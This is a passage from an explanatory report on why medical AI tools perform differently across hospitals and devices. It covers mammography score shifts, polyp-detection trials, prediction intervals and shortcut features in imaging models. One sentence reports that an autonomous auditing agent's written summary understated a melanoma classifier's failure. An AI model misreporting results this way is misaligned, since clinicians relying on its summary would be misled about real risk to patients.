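| Share flagged at the common threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at the common threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Specificity at the common threshold | 76.9% | 77.6% | 95.4% |
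| Best threshold for the device | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Specificity at that threshold | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |

The Philips scores were much lower for women both with and without cancer. Adjusting for age, breast density, family history, previous surgery and whether it was a woman's first screening left a gap of about 10 points, so differences between the women probably don't explain the gap.

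Using a separate threshold for each device reduced the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7%, while the number of flagged cancers rose from 109 to 111. Raising a single threshold could not have done both, because it can only remove flags. Separate thresholds helped because a score of 23 did not mean the same thing on every device.

Blum and colleagues conclude that the AI performed poorly on the Philips device even with a threshold specific to that device, and that a programme might have to stop using AI on such a device. The evidence for lost discrimination is weaker than this suggests. With the device-specific threshold, the AI detected 27 of 35 cancers instead of 23, a sensitivity of 77.1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 59.9% to 89.6%, which includes the sensitivity for Siemens.

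The sensitivities also reflect different trade-offs, because the rule for choosing thresholds produced a stricter one for Philips, with fewer false alarms and more missed cancers. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% for Philips, 86.8% for GE and 87.7% for Siemens, with heavily overlapping intervals. The program may well rank Philips images less accurately, but a hospital would need data on many more cancers to be confident of that.

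The figures for the device-specific thresholds are also probably somewhat optimistic, because Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to set some aside for testing, so they chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms. A threshold chosen this way partly fits chance features of that sample and would probably do a little worse on new mammograms.

Blum and colleagues suspect that ProFound was trained on too few Philips images. An iCAD executive told them that the company had used mostly images from Siemens, GE and Hologic devices, but iCAD has not published the details. Image processing, breast positioning and detector type are other possible causes.

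Radiologists who see the score itself can be misled even when the threshold is well chosen. In St. Gallen, a score of 28 was typical of a cancer on the Philips device but fell below the best threshold on the Siemens device. A radiologist reading images from both could take 28 as reassuring and dismiss a suspicious patch on a Philips image. Blum and colleagues report that neither the programme nor its radiologists initially knew how much the scores differed between devices.

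### Studies that found stable performance

The largest study to compare manufacturers found little variation. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, ran Mia on 275,900 examinations from Hologic, GE, Siemens and IMS Giotto devices. When they simulated replacing the second reader with Mia, the results for every manufacturer were no worse than those of human double reading, within a 10% margin. Kheiron employed some of the researchers, although an outside research company did the main statistical analysis.

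The simulation could not reveal much about shifted scores, because when Mia and the first reader disagreed, Sharma and colleagues used the decision that the arbitrator or second reader had made at the time. If a device had caused Mia to raise many false alarms, these would mostly have gone to arbitration, and the original decision would have cleared the women. The share of examinations needing arbitration did rise, from 3.3% to 12.3%.

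On its own, Mia had a sensitivity of 76.9% to 79.9% and a specificity of 89.2% to 89.9% at the three British centres, compared with 85.7% and 96.1% in Hungary. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to region, but each centre contributed images from only one manufacturer, and only the Hungarian images came from IMS Giotto machines. The effect of the device therefore cannot be separated from the effects of the women screened, the local screening interval or anything else about the centre. The British results were similar to each other, but other differences between those centres could have offset device effects.

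This study and the one in Aberdeen tested almost the same version of Mia, yet its specificity was 89.2% on Hologic images from Leeds and 52.7% on Hologic images from Aberdeen. The two teams defined healthy women slightly differently, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. A more plausible explanation is that devices from the same manufacturer differ. Kheiron had developed Mia on images from all four manufacturers in the larger study, but had not tested it on the model that Aberdeen used. A program can perform consistently across manufacturers and still fail on a new model or software version from one of them. The tests of Transpara on several makes of device may therefore not show how it would perform on other models or software versions from the same manufacturers.

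A study of prostate biopsies was better designed to isolate the scanner's effect. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) scanned 339 glass slides from 185 patients in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, each on the same three machines, one of which was a cheap compact scanner. Since the tissue was identical each time, any change in an AI model's answer had to come from the scanning.

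Researchers tested three models that grade how aggressive a cancer looks, and measured agreement between scans using a weighted kappa. This is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. For the five-level grade that pathologists commonly use, the models' average kappas across pairs of scanners were 0.96, 0.93 and 0.91. Most slides received the same grade on every scanner, and most differences were of one grade.

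This is good evidence that some models can tolerate a change of scanner, but it partly measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Muhammad Ali and colleagues compared the models with pathologists on images from only one scanner, where the models agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with one another. Nearly half the slides were benign, which makes high overall agreement easier to reach than among cancers alone. The finding may also not carry over to breast screening, because a pathology scanner starts from a finished slide, whereas a mammography device also determines the exposure.

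Other evidence suggests that lost discrimination deserves more attention than the Scottish and English results alone imply. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of AI programs working alone on more than 1.2 million examinations. Average discrimination was 0.89, but the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, ran from 0.73 to 0.96. Misplaced thresholds cannot explain this spread. The studies differed in their programs, patients and follow-up as well as their devices, so the spread is not an estimate of the scanner's effect. A hospital with disappointing results should still check how well the program ranks examinations before assuming that a new threshold will be enough.

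### What shifted scores would do to the MASAI procedure

In Aberdeen, St. Gallen and London, the programs ran without influencing anyone's care. The studies are therefore evidence about accuracy, and a hospital has to work out for itself how a shift would change a trial's effect.

The MASAI procedure saves about 46% of readings when seven in 100 examinations reach level 10 and go to two radiologists. If a different device raised the scores so that 25 in 100 reached that level, the saving would shrink to 37.5%. The hospital would notice quickly because its radiologists would be busier than planned.

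A device that lowered the scores would be more dangerous. If only two examinations in 100 reached level 10, the reduction in readings would rise to 49%, and the procedure would seem to work even better than in Malmö. But some cancers that would have had two readers in Malmö would now have one. Some would fall below level 8, so the software would not mark them. The hospital might learn of the problem only when more women returned with interval cancers, up to two years later.

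A hospital could adjust the thresholds for marks, double reading and the "extra high risk" warning so that each applies to the same share of examinations as in Malmö. This would restore the workload, but it would restore the benefit only if the software still ranked cancers as well as it did in Malmö and the radiologists understood what the new scores meant.

### Misreading the flag rate

The last section's formula for estimating prevalence from flags can give a badly wrong estimate after an acquisition shift. If a tool has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in the trial, and a new device raises the share of women the tool flags at an ordinary screening clinic to 48%, the formula gives a breast cancer prevalence of (0.48 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 57%.

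The formula is correct, but its inputs no longer apply. At its original threshold, Mia had a sensitivity of 97.3% and a specificity of 52.7% in Aberdeen. With those values, a flag rate of 47.7% implies a prevalence of 0.8%, which matches the proportion of women whose cancers the service found. The researchers could calculate that sensitivity and specificity only because they already knew who had cancer.

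Lower scores produce the opposite error. In St. Gallen, ProFound flagged 5.0% of Philips mammograms at the common threshold. Putting this rate into the formula with the sensitivity and specificity from the Siemens device would give a prevalence of about −27%.

Neither result is believable, but smaller shifts can produce plausible ones. In the pneumonia example from Lipton and colleagues, the jump in flags in January could come from an outbreak or from a new X-ray machine that the hospital installed over the holidays. If the machine is the cause but managers assume an outbreak and apply the prior-odds correction, they will raise every patient's predicted risk when the scores are already too high.

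Resetting the threshold until the flag rate returns to normal can also hide a loss of accuracy. For example, a tool might flag 1,300 of 10,000 women, including 72 of the 80 who have cancer. If a new device makes the tool rank women less accurately, and the hospital adjusts the threshold until the tool again flags 1,300, these might include only 56 of the women with cancer. The flag rate would be unchanged, but 16 more women with cancer would go unflagged. Kelly and colleagues had to rely on recall rates for their first adjustment because they did not yet know which women had cancer. This was a reasonable first step, but recall rates alone could not have revealed such a loss.

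A hospital can often tell an acquisition shift from a change in its patients by comparing machines. An outbreak should affect patients on every machine, whereas in Aberdeen the jumps followed each machine's upgrade. Image files usually record the software version, and radiologists' recall rates provide another comparison. Technicians also regularly image a test object with breast-like structures. Mackenzie and colleagues compared images of such an object taken on one Fujifilm machine before and after an update, and found higher contrast in the later image at almost the same exposure. But a test object cannot show how an AI program will score real breasts, partly because the processing may treat breast tissue differently.

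Before using new processing software for patient care, a hospital could test its effect on the AI program with the same design as the prostate study. The hospital would need stored raw recordings from women whose diagnoses it now knows, and it would have to be able to run both the old and new software. It could then process each recording with both versions and give both images to the AI program. Any difference in scores would come from the upgrade, and the hospital could use the known cancers to check whether the program's ranking had become less accurate. This would not work for a new detector or a different exposure, because those change the raw recording itself.

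## What have repeated trials in different hospitals found?

A single unit in Malmö read all the images in MASAI, so the trial cannot show how much a tool's effect varies between hospitals. Researchers in Asia, Europe and North America have tested polyp-detection software for colonoscopy in dozens of randomized trials, which together can show that variation.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. She mainly looks for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes those she finds. The software draws a box on the live video around anything that resembles a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether it is one. Most trials report the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

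### Forty-eight trials

Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, combined 48 trials of 16 products, with 38,986 patients in total. With patients from all the trials counted together, endoscopists found adenomas in 45.3% of those examined with the software and 38.6% of those examined without it. The rate was higher with the software in 42 trials and lower in six. Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection*, pooled 44 trials and estimated that the detection rate was 21% higher with the software (risk ratio 1.21, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.28).

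The average is therefore well established, but results differed between the trials. The table shows seven of the 11 trials of one product, GI Genius, with rates calculated from the patient counts that Shinozaki and colleagues list.

| Country | Centres | Detection rate without the software | Detection rate with it | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy (2020) | 3 | 40.4% | 54.8% | 1.36 |
| Denmark | 4 | 46.6% | 59.0% | 1.27 |
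| United States | 1 | 34.4% | 42.5% | 1.24 |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 48.4% | 56.6% | 1.17 |
| France | 1 | 33.7% | 37.5% | 1.11 |
| Spain | 6 | 61.8% | 64.2% | 1.04 |
| Spain, Italy, Germany and Belgium | 17 | 36.6% | 32.7% | 0.89 |

Chance accounts for some of the variation between these trials' results. The last trial had only 430 patients, too few to rule out a benefit. But the 95% intervals for the Italian and Spanish trials, roughly 1.16 to 1.59 and 0.99 to 1.10, do not overlap. Lou, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for colorectal neoplasia detection during colonoscopy*, analysed 33 trials of various products and estimated that 79% of the variation between results reflected real differences in effect rather than chance (*I²* = 79%).

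### The range for a new hospital

A confidence interval for the average effect narrows with every trial, whether or not the trials agree. A hospital estimating the effect on its own wards needs the prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting will probably fall.

Suppose researchers pool 40 trials, using the logarithm of the risk ratio so that a doubling and a halving of risk are equally far from no effect. The mean log risk ratio is 0.20, its standard error is 0.03, and the true effects in different settings have a standard deviation of 0.15. With 40 trials, a 95% interval extends about 2.02 standard errors either side of the mean.

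confidence interval = 0.20 ± 2.02 × 0.03

prediction interval = 0.20 ± 2.02 × √(0.03² + 0.15²)

Converted back into ratios, the average effect is 1.22, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 1.30 and a prediction interval of 0.90 to 1.66. The tool almost certainly increases detections on average, but about one new setting in ten would see fewer detections with it than without it. Thousands more trials would hardly narrow the prediction interval, because they would reduce the standard error of the average (0.03) but not the standard deviation between settings (0.15). Even if the average were known perfectly, the interval would still be 0.91 to 1.64.

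The real figures for colonoscopy are close to these. Lou and colleagues estimated an average risk ratio of 1.24, with a confidence interval from 1.16 to 1.33 and a prediction interval from 0.89 to 1.74. Many summaries quote only the average and its confidence interval, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs the prediction interval.

The prediction interval has weaknesses too. It usually assumes that effects follow a bell curve, and it needs enough trials to estimate how much the effects vary. It also combines every source of variation, including the product, the patients and the conduct of the trial. A hospital that knew why the effect varied could estimate where in the interval its own effect would fall.

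### Detection without the software

One explanation is that the software helps most where endoscopists miss the most. Lou and colleagues conclude that endoscopists with lower detection rates tend to gain more, and grouping the 48 trials by their control groups' detection rates suggests the same.

| Detection rate in the control group | Trials | Overall rate without the software | Overall rate with it | Risk ratio |
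|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 15 | 22.1% | 30.1% | 1.36 |
| 30% to 45% | 20 | 38.3% | 45.2% | 1.18 |
| Above 45% | 13 | 55.3% | 60.1% | 1.09 |

These are simple sums of patients, and they exaggerate the pattern. A control group that happens to include unusually few patients with adenomas both puts its trial in the top row and makes the trial's risk ratio too high. Ratios also can't rise as far when the starting rate is high. The absolute gain varies less, from 8.0 percentage points in the top row to 4.8 in the bottom row.

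A detection rate can be low because the patients are young, rather than because endoscopists are missing many adenomas. Younger people have fewer adenomas, and ten of the 15 trials in the top row took place in mainland China, where the patients' average age was between 46 and 51, compared with about 61 in the Spanish trial of GI Genius. A hospital with a detection rate of 25% could have careless endoscopists or young patients, and it would have obvious room for improvement only if the endoscopists were careless. To find out which, it would need to know its *miss rate*, which researchers measure by examining the same patient twice in a row.

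### Experience

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) pooled five trials with 3,158 patients. The risk ratio was 1.17, slightly below the average for all endoscopists, although beginners might be expected to benefit most if the software makes up for missed polyps. The prediction interval ran from 0.95 to 1.46, but it is very uncertain because it is based on only five trials.

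Individual trials have had different results. In Hong Kong, trainees who had each done fewer than 500 colonoscopies raised their detection rate from 44.5% to 57.5% with the software. In Japan, trainees who had done at most 20 had a rate of 61.0% without it and 58.4% with it. The Japanese trial had only 231 patients and was designed to compare miss rates, so it is weak evidence that the software doesn't help. But it also shows that a detection rate is a poor measure of skill. These near-beginners had a higher rate than most experts in other trials, probably because about half of their patients had already had a positive stool test.

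Evidence from skin cancer diagnosis suggests that experience plays a more complicated role. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021), a philosophical critique of such trials, describes a study in which less experienced dermatologists benefited significantly from the AI and often accepted its diagnosis even when they had been confident of a different one. Experienced dermatologists benefited only marginally. They rarely abandoned a confident diagnosis to agree with the AI, and when they did, they tended to end up with the wrong one. Experience would then be an effect modifier that can turn the AI's benefit into harm in some cases.

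### Patients and polyps

The Spanish trial was the largest to find no clear gain. All 3,213 participants had tested positive on a stool test. Endoscopists found advanced growths, the kind most likely to become cancer, in 34.8% of people when using the software and 34.6% without it, according to HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate*. People with a positive test have more and larger growths, so an endoscopist is likely to find at least one without the software.

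This cannot be the whole explanation. An Italian trial at five centres also recruited people with positive stool tests. Its endoscopists found adenomas in 217 of 405 patients with the software and 179 of 395 without it. The Italian hospitals used a different product, CADEYE, so the two trials differ in software as well as country.

The size of the polyps may matter more than the reason for the examination. Xu (2026), in *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size*, combined 13 trials and found that almost all the gain came from polyps of 5 millimetres or less. For polyps of 10 millimetres or more, the estimated effect was close to zero. Soleymanjahi and colleagues found that the share of patients with an advanced growth detected rose slightly, from 11.5% to 12.7%, but endoscopists using the software also removed almost two extra harmless polyps per ten examinations.

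A hospital could therefore reproduce the gain in detection and still prevent few cancers. Endoscopists with higher detection rates have fewer patients who develop bowel cancer between examinations, but they may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as how thoroughly they inspect the bowel. If the software raises the detection rate mainly by highlighting tiny polyps, the same rise may prevent fewer cancers. Genin and Grote give this as an example of a wider problem with trials that measure detection instead of health outcomes.

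### Equipment

Polyp software can mark only what the camera shows. An Endocuff is a sleeve with soft projections that fits over the tip of the colonoscope and flattens folds in the bowel wall. *Integration of Endocuff‐Assisted and Computer‐Aided Colonoscopy*, which pooled randomized trials, found that the detection rate with both the Endocuff and the software was 1.13 times the rate with the software alone (confidence interval 1.04 to 1.22). A view of the whole bowel wall is thus a support factor for the software, and that view depends on the endoscopist's technique and the patient's bowel preparation as well as on the device.

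It is harder to say whether equipment explains the variation between trials, because many trials recorded too little about it. The Hong Kong investigators prohibited such attachments, while those in an American trial of the same period neither required nor tracked them. Few trials reported software versions, so Shinozaki and colleagues used the year of publication as a rough substitute. They found no clear difference between products, whose estimated effects overlapped widely. Results for GI Genius alone also vary too much for the choice of product to be the main explanation.

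### Routine use and the pressure of a trial

Some studies of everyday practice have been less encouraging than the trials. The medical news site MDedge describes a meta-analysis by Harsh Patel and colleagues of eight non-randomized studies with 9,782 patients. Endoscopists had a detection rate of 44% with the software and 38% without it. The risk ratio was 1.11, with a confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.28.

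The interval includes both 1, which means no effect, and 1.21, the average from the trials, so the studies don't establish the failure to reproduce the trials that headlines reported. The studies were also not randomized, so endoscopists might have used the software more often for patients with fewer adenomas. At least one hospital's records support the trials. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* reports the improvement after matching patients on characteristics such as age, sex and the reason for the examination.

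Patel and colleagues suggest that endoscopists in a trial feel pressure to show a benefit, whereas in ordinary practice they use the software as they please. According to The Hospitalist's *Jury is still out on CADe*, they also mention underuse of the software as a possible cause of the weaker result and recommend more randomized trials under everyday conditions.

Genin and Grote analyse how such pressure can distort a trial. In a *Hawthorne effect*, people behave differently because they know they are being observed. If endoscopists in both groups concentrate harder than usual, the comparison between the groups may be fair, but both rates will be higher than in ordinary care, and nobody knows how large the difference would be once the observers leave. In a *John Henry effect*, named after the American folk hero who raced a steam drill, members of the control group try to beat the software,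 which would make it look less useful than it is. Endoscopists who have the software might also compete with it, which would make it look more useful.

Researchers in China tried to deal with this by hiding from endoscopists whether the software was real. A senior colleague watched a second screen and used a laser pointer to show the endoscopist every alert. In the control group, a sham program produced alerts on bubbles, faeces and folds. The detection rate was 34% with the real software and 28% with the sham, a ratio of 1.22. The ratio was 1.43 in the same researchers' earlier trial, which had no sham. The fall is consistent with enthusiasm having inflated the earlier result, though chance could easily explain it. Genin and Grote object that the sham may have distracted endoscopists in the control group, which would exaggerate the real software's benefit. They would prefer a control group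 in which a senior colleague supervises endoscopists without false alerts.

Trials at a single hospital may be especially prone to these effects, since a few enthusiasts can run the study and perform most of the examinations. In the 26 single-centre trials that Shinozaki and colleagues listed, the overall detection rate rose from 33.6% to 41.8%, a ratio of 1.25. In the 22 multicentre trials, it rose from 42.3% to 47.9%, a ratio of 1.13. Enthusiasm is one possible reason for the larger increase in single-centre trials, and their lower starting rates are another. When Shinozaki and colleagues restricted their analysis to multicentre trials, only GI Genius still had a statistically clear benefit, although most estimates favoured the software. A hospital without a research team should probably expect an increase closer to the multicentre figure.

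### Clinicians, novelty and the path to the patient

A trial with thousands of patients may involve only a handful of clinicians. When Genin and Grote reviewed the first few randomized trials of clinical AI, those that stated the number had between four and eight clinicians each. If researchers randomly split three senior and three junior endoscopists into two equal groups, one with the software and one without, all three seniors end up in the same group one time in ten. Genin and Grote recommend assigning patients to clinicians first and then randomizing each examination, so that every clinician works under both conditions. This makes the comparison within the trial fair, but six endoscopists are still not a good sample of endoscopists worldwide.

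The effect may also change over time. In a short trial, clinicians are still learning what the software can do and how severely it rates cases. Later they may learn to ignore its alerts or come to depend on them. Junior doctors who always work with the software may never become as skilled as the colleagues who tested it, and the trial would then not have included clinicians like them. Genin and Grote therefore call for trials that last longer than a few weeks and track how the difference between the groups changes.

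They also argue that researchers should look for the mechanism behind an AI tool's effect in "an institutional and procedural pathway". Unlike a drug, which acts through the body, polyp software acts through an endoscopist who looks again at a fold, removes what she sees and sends it to a laboratory. Studying this pathway requires interviews and observation as well as statistics.

Google Health's software for diabetic eye disease shows how a tool can fail in a new clinic before anyone reads its output. Google introduced the software, which examines photographs of the retina, in 11 clinics in Thailand. To protect its accuracy, the software accepted only high-quality images. Staff often had to take the photographs in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of them. Staff asked those patients to come back another day. Slow internet connections also made it difficult to upload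 images.

A hypothetical example shows how this could lower the sensitivity found at a better-equipped clinic. Suppose the program detects the disease in 90% of affected patients whose images it accepts. Of 100 patients with the disease, it rejects the images of 20, and ten of those never return. The clinic screens the other 90 and detects the disease in 81. Sensitivity across all 100 patients is therefore 81%, although the program is as accurate as before.

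The Thai project was not a randomized trial. Genin and Grote point out that a trial in such clinics could overestimate the benefit if investigators analysed only the patients with usable images, who would tend to be richer and attend better-equipped clinics. They recommend including an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which counts every patient in their assigned group, even if the program rejected their images. A hospital with bad lighting would still need to replace the trial's rejection rate with its own.

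### When is the next hospital like another draw?

A prediction interval treats the trial settings and the new hospital as random draws from the same population. Researchers don't choose trial hospitals at random, but the assumption can still be reasonable if a well-informed person, before seeing any results, would have no reason to expect a larger or smaller effect in the new hospital than in the others. Statisticians call such settings *exchangeable*.

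A mid-sized German hospital with ordinary patients and a current version of CADEYE is fairly similar to the hospitals in the trials. Several trials included endoscopists from Germany and neighbouring countries. The hospital's managers could use the prediction interval as a starting estimate, perhaps shifted downwards because hospitals that volunteer for trials tend to be more enthusiastic about the software.

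A hospital that examines only people with positive stool tests should not use the interval from all trials, because this selection of patients may affect the result. It could use only trials in similar patients, but there are far fewer of these and two of them disagree. In general, matching trials to a hospital on more characteristics makes them more relevant but gives a less reliable estimate of the spread, because fewer trials remain.

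Even a perfect analysis of the trials would be of little use to hospitals unlike those that ran them. None of the 48 trials took place in Africa, South America or South Asia. A clinic in rural Kenya with older colonoscopes and an unreliable power supply can't be treated as another sample from the same group of hospitals, and neither can a hospital in Milan that installs a completely redesigned program. The interval describes how much the effect has varied among places that ran trials, so it doesn't cover conditions that none of them had. Cartwright's warning about inferring from many cases applies here too.

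### Breast screening outside Sweden

To calculate a prediction interval from MASAI alone, researchers would have to use an estimate from another source of how much the effect varies between hospitals. If the effect on interval cancers varied as much as in the invented example above, MASAI's ratio of 0.88 would give a range of roughly 0.58 to 1.34 for a new hospital. The top of that range is well above 1.20, the non-inferiority limit the investigators had set.

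The comparator also changes from country to country. Britain and Sweden both use double reading, so the question there is whether software can safely take over part of one radiologist's work. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so software is used in addition to that radiologist.

Suppose that one radiologist finds 66 of 100 cancers, two find 74, and one with AI finds 80. With AI, a double-reading programme would find six more cancers and a single-reading one 14 more, so the Swedish comparison would understate what an American clinic would gain. But American radiologists recall a much larger share of women for further tests than Swedish ones do. If this means that a single American radiologist already finds 78 of the 100, AI would add only two, and it would matter more whether AI reduced false alarms. A trial that compares AI with double reading cannot show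 how many more cancers AI would find, or whether it would reduce false alarms, in a clinic that has always used single reading.

New trials are under way in both countries. In February 2025 the British government announced the EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), with plans to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. The aim was to test whether one specialist with AI could safely do a job that now takes two, which the government said could free hundreds of radiologists for other work. In 2021, a review for the UK National Screening Committee found that the evidence was not yet good enough to judge the accuracy of AI in screening programmes. Britain invites women every three years, a longer gap than in Sweden, so interval cancers have more time to appear and a trial that counts them has to follow women for longer.

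In 2025, researchers led by UCLA and UC Davis announced PRISM, a randomized trial in the United States that compares radiologists reading mammograms with and without AI. It tests whether the software helps them detect more cancers and recall fewer healthy women. Neither EDITH nor PRISM had reported results when MASAI's final figures appeared in January 2026. Because the three trials use different comparators, they measure different effects, and averaging their results would make little sense.

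## Does knowing which input features a model uses show where it will work?

A hospital without comparable trials can still examine the model. If its staff knew that a pneumonia model responds to cloudy patches in the lungs, they might expect it to work on their own X-rays. They would be less confident if they knew it responds to the marker a technician places in the corner of the image.

Knowing which features a model uses can mean any of three things. It can mean knowing the model's *input variables*, such as age, blood pressure and planned operation. For a model that reads images, these are only pixels, so a hospital learns almost nothing from a list of them. It can also mean knowing that changing a given property of the input changes the model's output (*feature dependence*). That property need not be an input variable. Brightness, for example, belongs to the image as a whole. Or it can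 mean knowing why a feature is associated with the disease. For example, staff X-ray patients at the bedside when they are too ill to walk to the radiology department, and such patients have pneumonia more often, so any trace that a bedside machine leaves on an image will be associated with pneumonia.

### Finding out what changes the output

The most direct way to show that a model depends on a feature is to change that feature, keep everything else the same and run the model again. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes a program that chooses suitable changes for a given clinic and tests them automatically. In a test on a leading melanoma classifier, modest changes in brightness lowered sensitivity from 59% to 47%, and the classifier also did worse when the lesion filled less of the image. The program's written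 summary understated the problem by warning that the classifier would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting, when a sensitivity of 47% means missing more than half.

Kuhn and Buettner then ran the classifier on photographs from other hospitals, where lesions were often off-centre and unevenly lit. Discrimination fell by more than 15%. This fits the prediction, but the photographs also showed more hair and clothing and came from different patients, so lighting or framing may not have caused the fall.

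Another of their experiments suggests that knowing which feature a model depends on can leave much of its failure at a new hospital unexplained. They trained models to find cancer in tissue slides from four hospitals and tested them on slides from a fifth, which used a different staining process. Discrimination was on average 7% lower at the fifth hospital. Retraining the models on images with artificially varied staining recovered up to 15% of that loss, so most of it remained. Either the artificial variation didn't imitate the fifth hospital's stain well, or something besides staining had changed.

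Researchers can alter only the properties they think of and know how to change. It is easy to brighten an image, but hard to make a breast look denser without changing anything else. They can instead train a second network to produce *counterfactual images*, which differ from the original as little as possible but receive a different score from the model being tested. If the second network turns a low-scoring chest X-ray into a high-scoring one by adding a cloudy patch, the model probably responds to such patches. But the second network may change several properties at once, especially if they usually occur together in its training images, and then researchers can't tell which one changed the score.

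*Attribution maps* colour each part of an image by its estimated contribution to the output. Software makes this estimate from the model's internal calculations, so it needs no altered images. A map shows where the model is sensitive, but not which feature it is sensitive to. If a patch of lung is highlighted, the model could be responding to a tumour there or to the graininess of the image.

Some saliency maps do not even show which input features a model uses. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the numbers that a network had learned with random ones. A map that depends on what the network learned should then change completely. Several methods passed this test, but others produced nearly the same maps as before, because those maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the image.

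*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared saliency maps with the regions that radiologists had outlined on chest X-rays. Every method located abnormalities less accurately than a radiologist did, particularly small or irregular ones. This is a good reason not to use the maps to point out disease, but it is weaker evidence that they misrepresent what the model uses. If a model relies on a marker in the corner of the image, a correct map would highlight the marker instead of the abnormality.

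### Recognizing the hospital instead of the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed how misleading a pneumonia model's test results can be when the model can tell where an image came from. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

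A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had a discrimination of 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined, but only 0.805 among the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 among the NIH images. The combined figure is higher because discrimination compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, and about 73% of the pairs in the combined test images consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would get all of these pairs right, along with half of the pairs from the same hospital by chance. Zech and colleagues calculated that its discrimination would be 0.861.

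This strategy was possible because the images contained information about their source. A second network, trained to identify that source, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Zech and colleagues divided some NIH images into 49 regions and found that an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. The corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark left or right, were especially informative.

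Zech and colleagues separately tested whether a network that can recognize the hospital uses this ability to predict pneumonia. They assembled several sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia in the training images | Discrimination on new images from the same two hospitals | Discrimination in Indiana |
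|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis in the training data, the pneumonia network seemed to perform better on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but did worse in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network relied on features that identify the hospital, and it was obtained by altering the training data, without any map of the network. Zech and colleagues call heatmaps and similar methods inexact.

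A hospital that knew about this dependence would be right to disregard the figure of 0.931, but it might then choose the wrong network. In Indiana, discrimination was 0.815 for the network trained on both hospitals' natural mix of patients, 0.756 for one trained only on Mount Sinai images and 0.725 for one trained only on NIH images. The Indiana data included just 39 cases of pneumonia, so these differences could be due to chance. Still, the network with the known flaw may have been the best of the three, perhaps because it had learned more about lungs from the larger set of images.

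The same problem can occur within one hospital. A network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. This result did not show how the network told them apart. The researchers noticed only after inspecting the images that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

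### A difference in measurement between two delivery rooms

Known inputs can make a failure much easier to diagnose. Researchers in Israel built a model that uses labour records to warn staff when a woman may need an emergency caesarean. A version trained on about 100,000 births at one hospital had a discrimination of 0.86 and did about as well at a second hospital. A version trained at the second hospital did worse at the first, where its discrimination dropped from 0.84 to 0.77.

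The researchers compared how the two hospitals recorded each input and found a difference in *fetal head station*, the distance the baby's head has descended through the mother's pelvis. Clinicians estimate it in centimetres above or below a bony landmark, and their estimates vary with training and local habit. Staff at the first hospital used the whole scale from −3 to +3, while staff at the second mostly recorded values between −2 and +2. After the researchers aligned the two hospitals' values at each stage of cervical dilation, discrimination rose to 0.82, recovering about five of the seven lost points.

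This would have been much harder with a model that reads images, because no single pixel corresponds to head station. But the researchers looked for the cause only after they had measured the drop. The same difference in recording did no visible harm when they moved a model in the other direction, so knowing about it beforehand would not have shown that the model would fail. The repair also assumes that labour progresses similarly in both hospitals' patients. If babies' heads really had been higher or lower at one hospital, aligning the records would have erased that difference.

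### Does a blood-pressure alarm predict or only measure?

The Hypotension Prediction Index, made by Edwards Lifesciences, analyses the pressure wave in a patient's artery during surgery. It scores the risk that blood pressure will soon fall too low from 0 to 100, with "too low" usually defined as a mean pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). Anaesthetists can then give fluids or drugs before the pressure drops.

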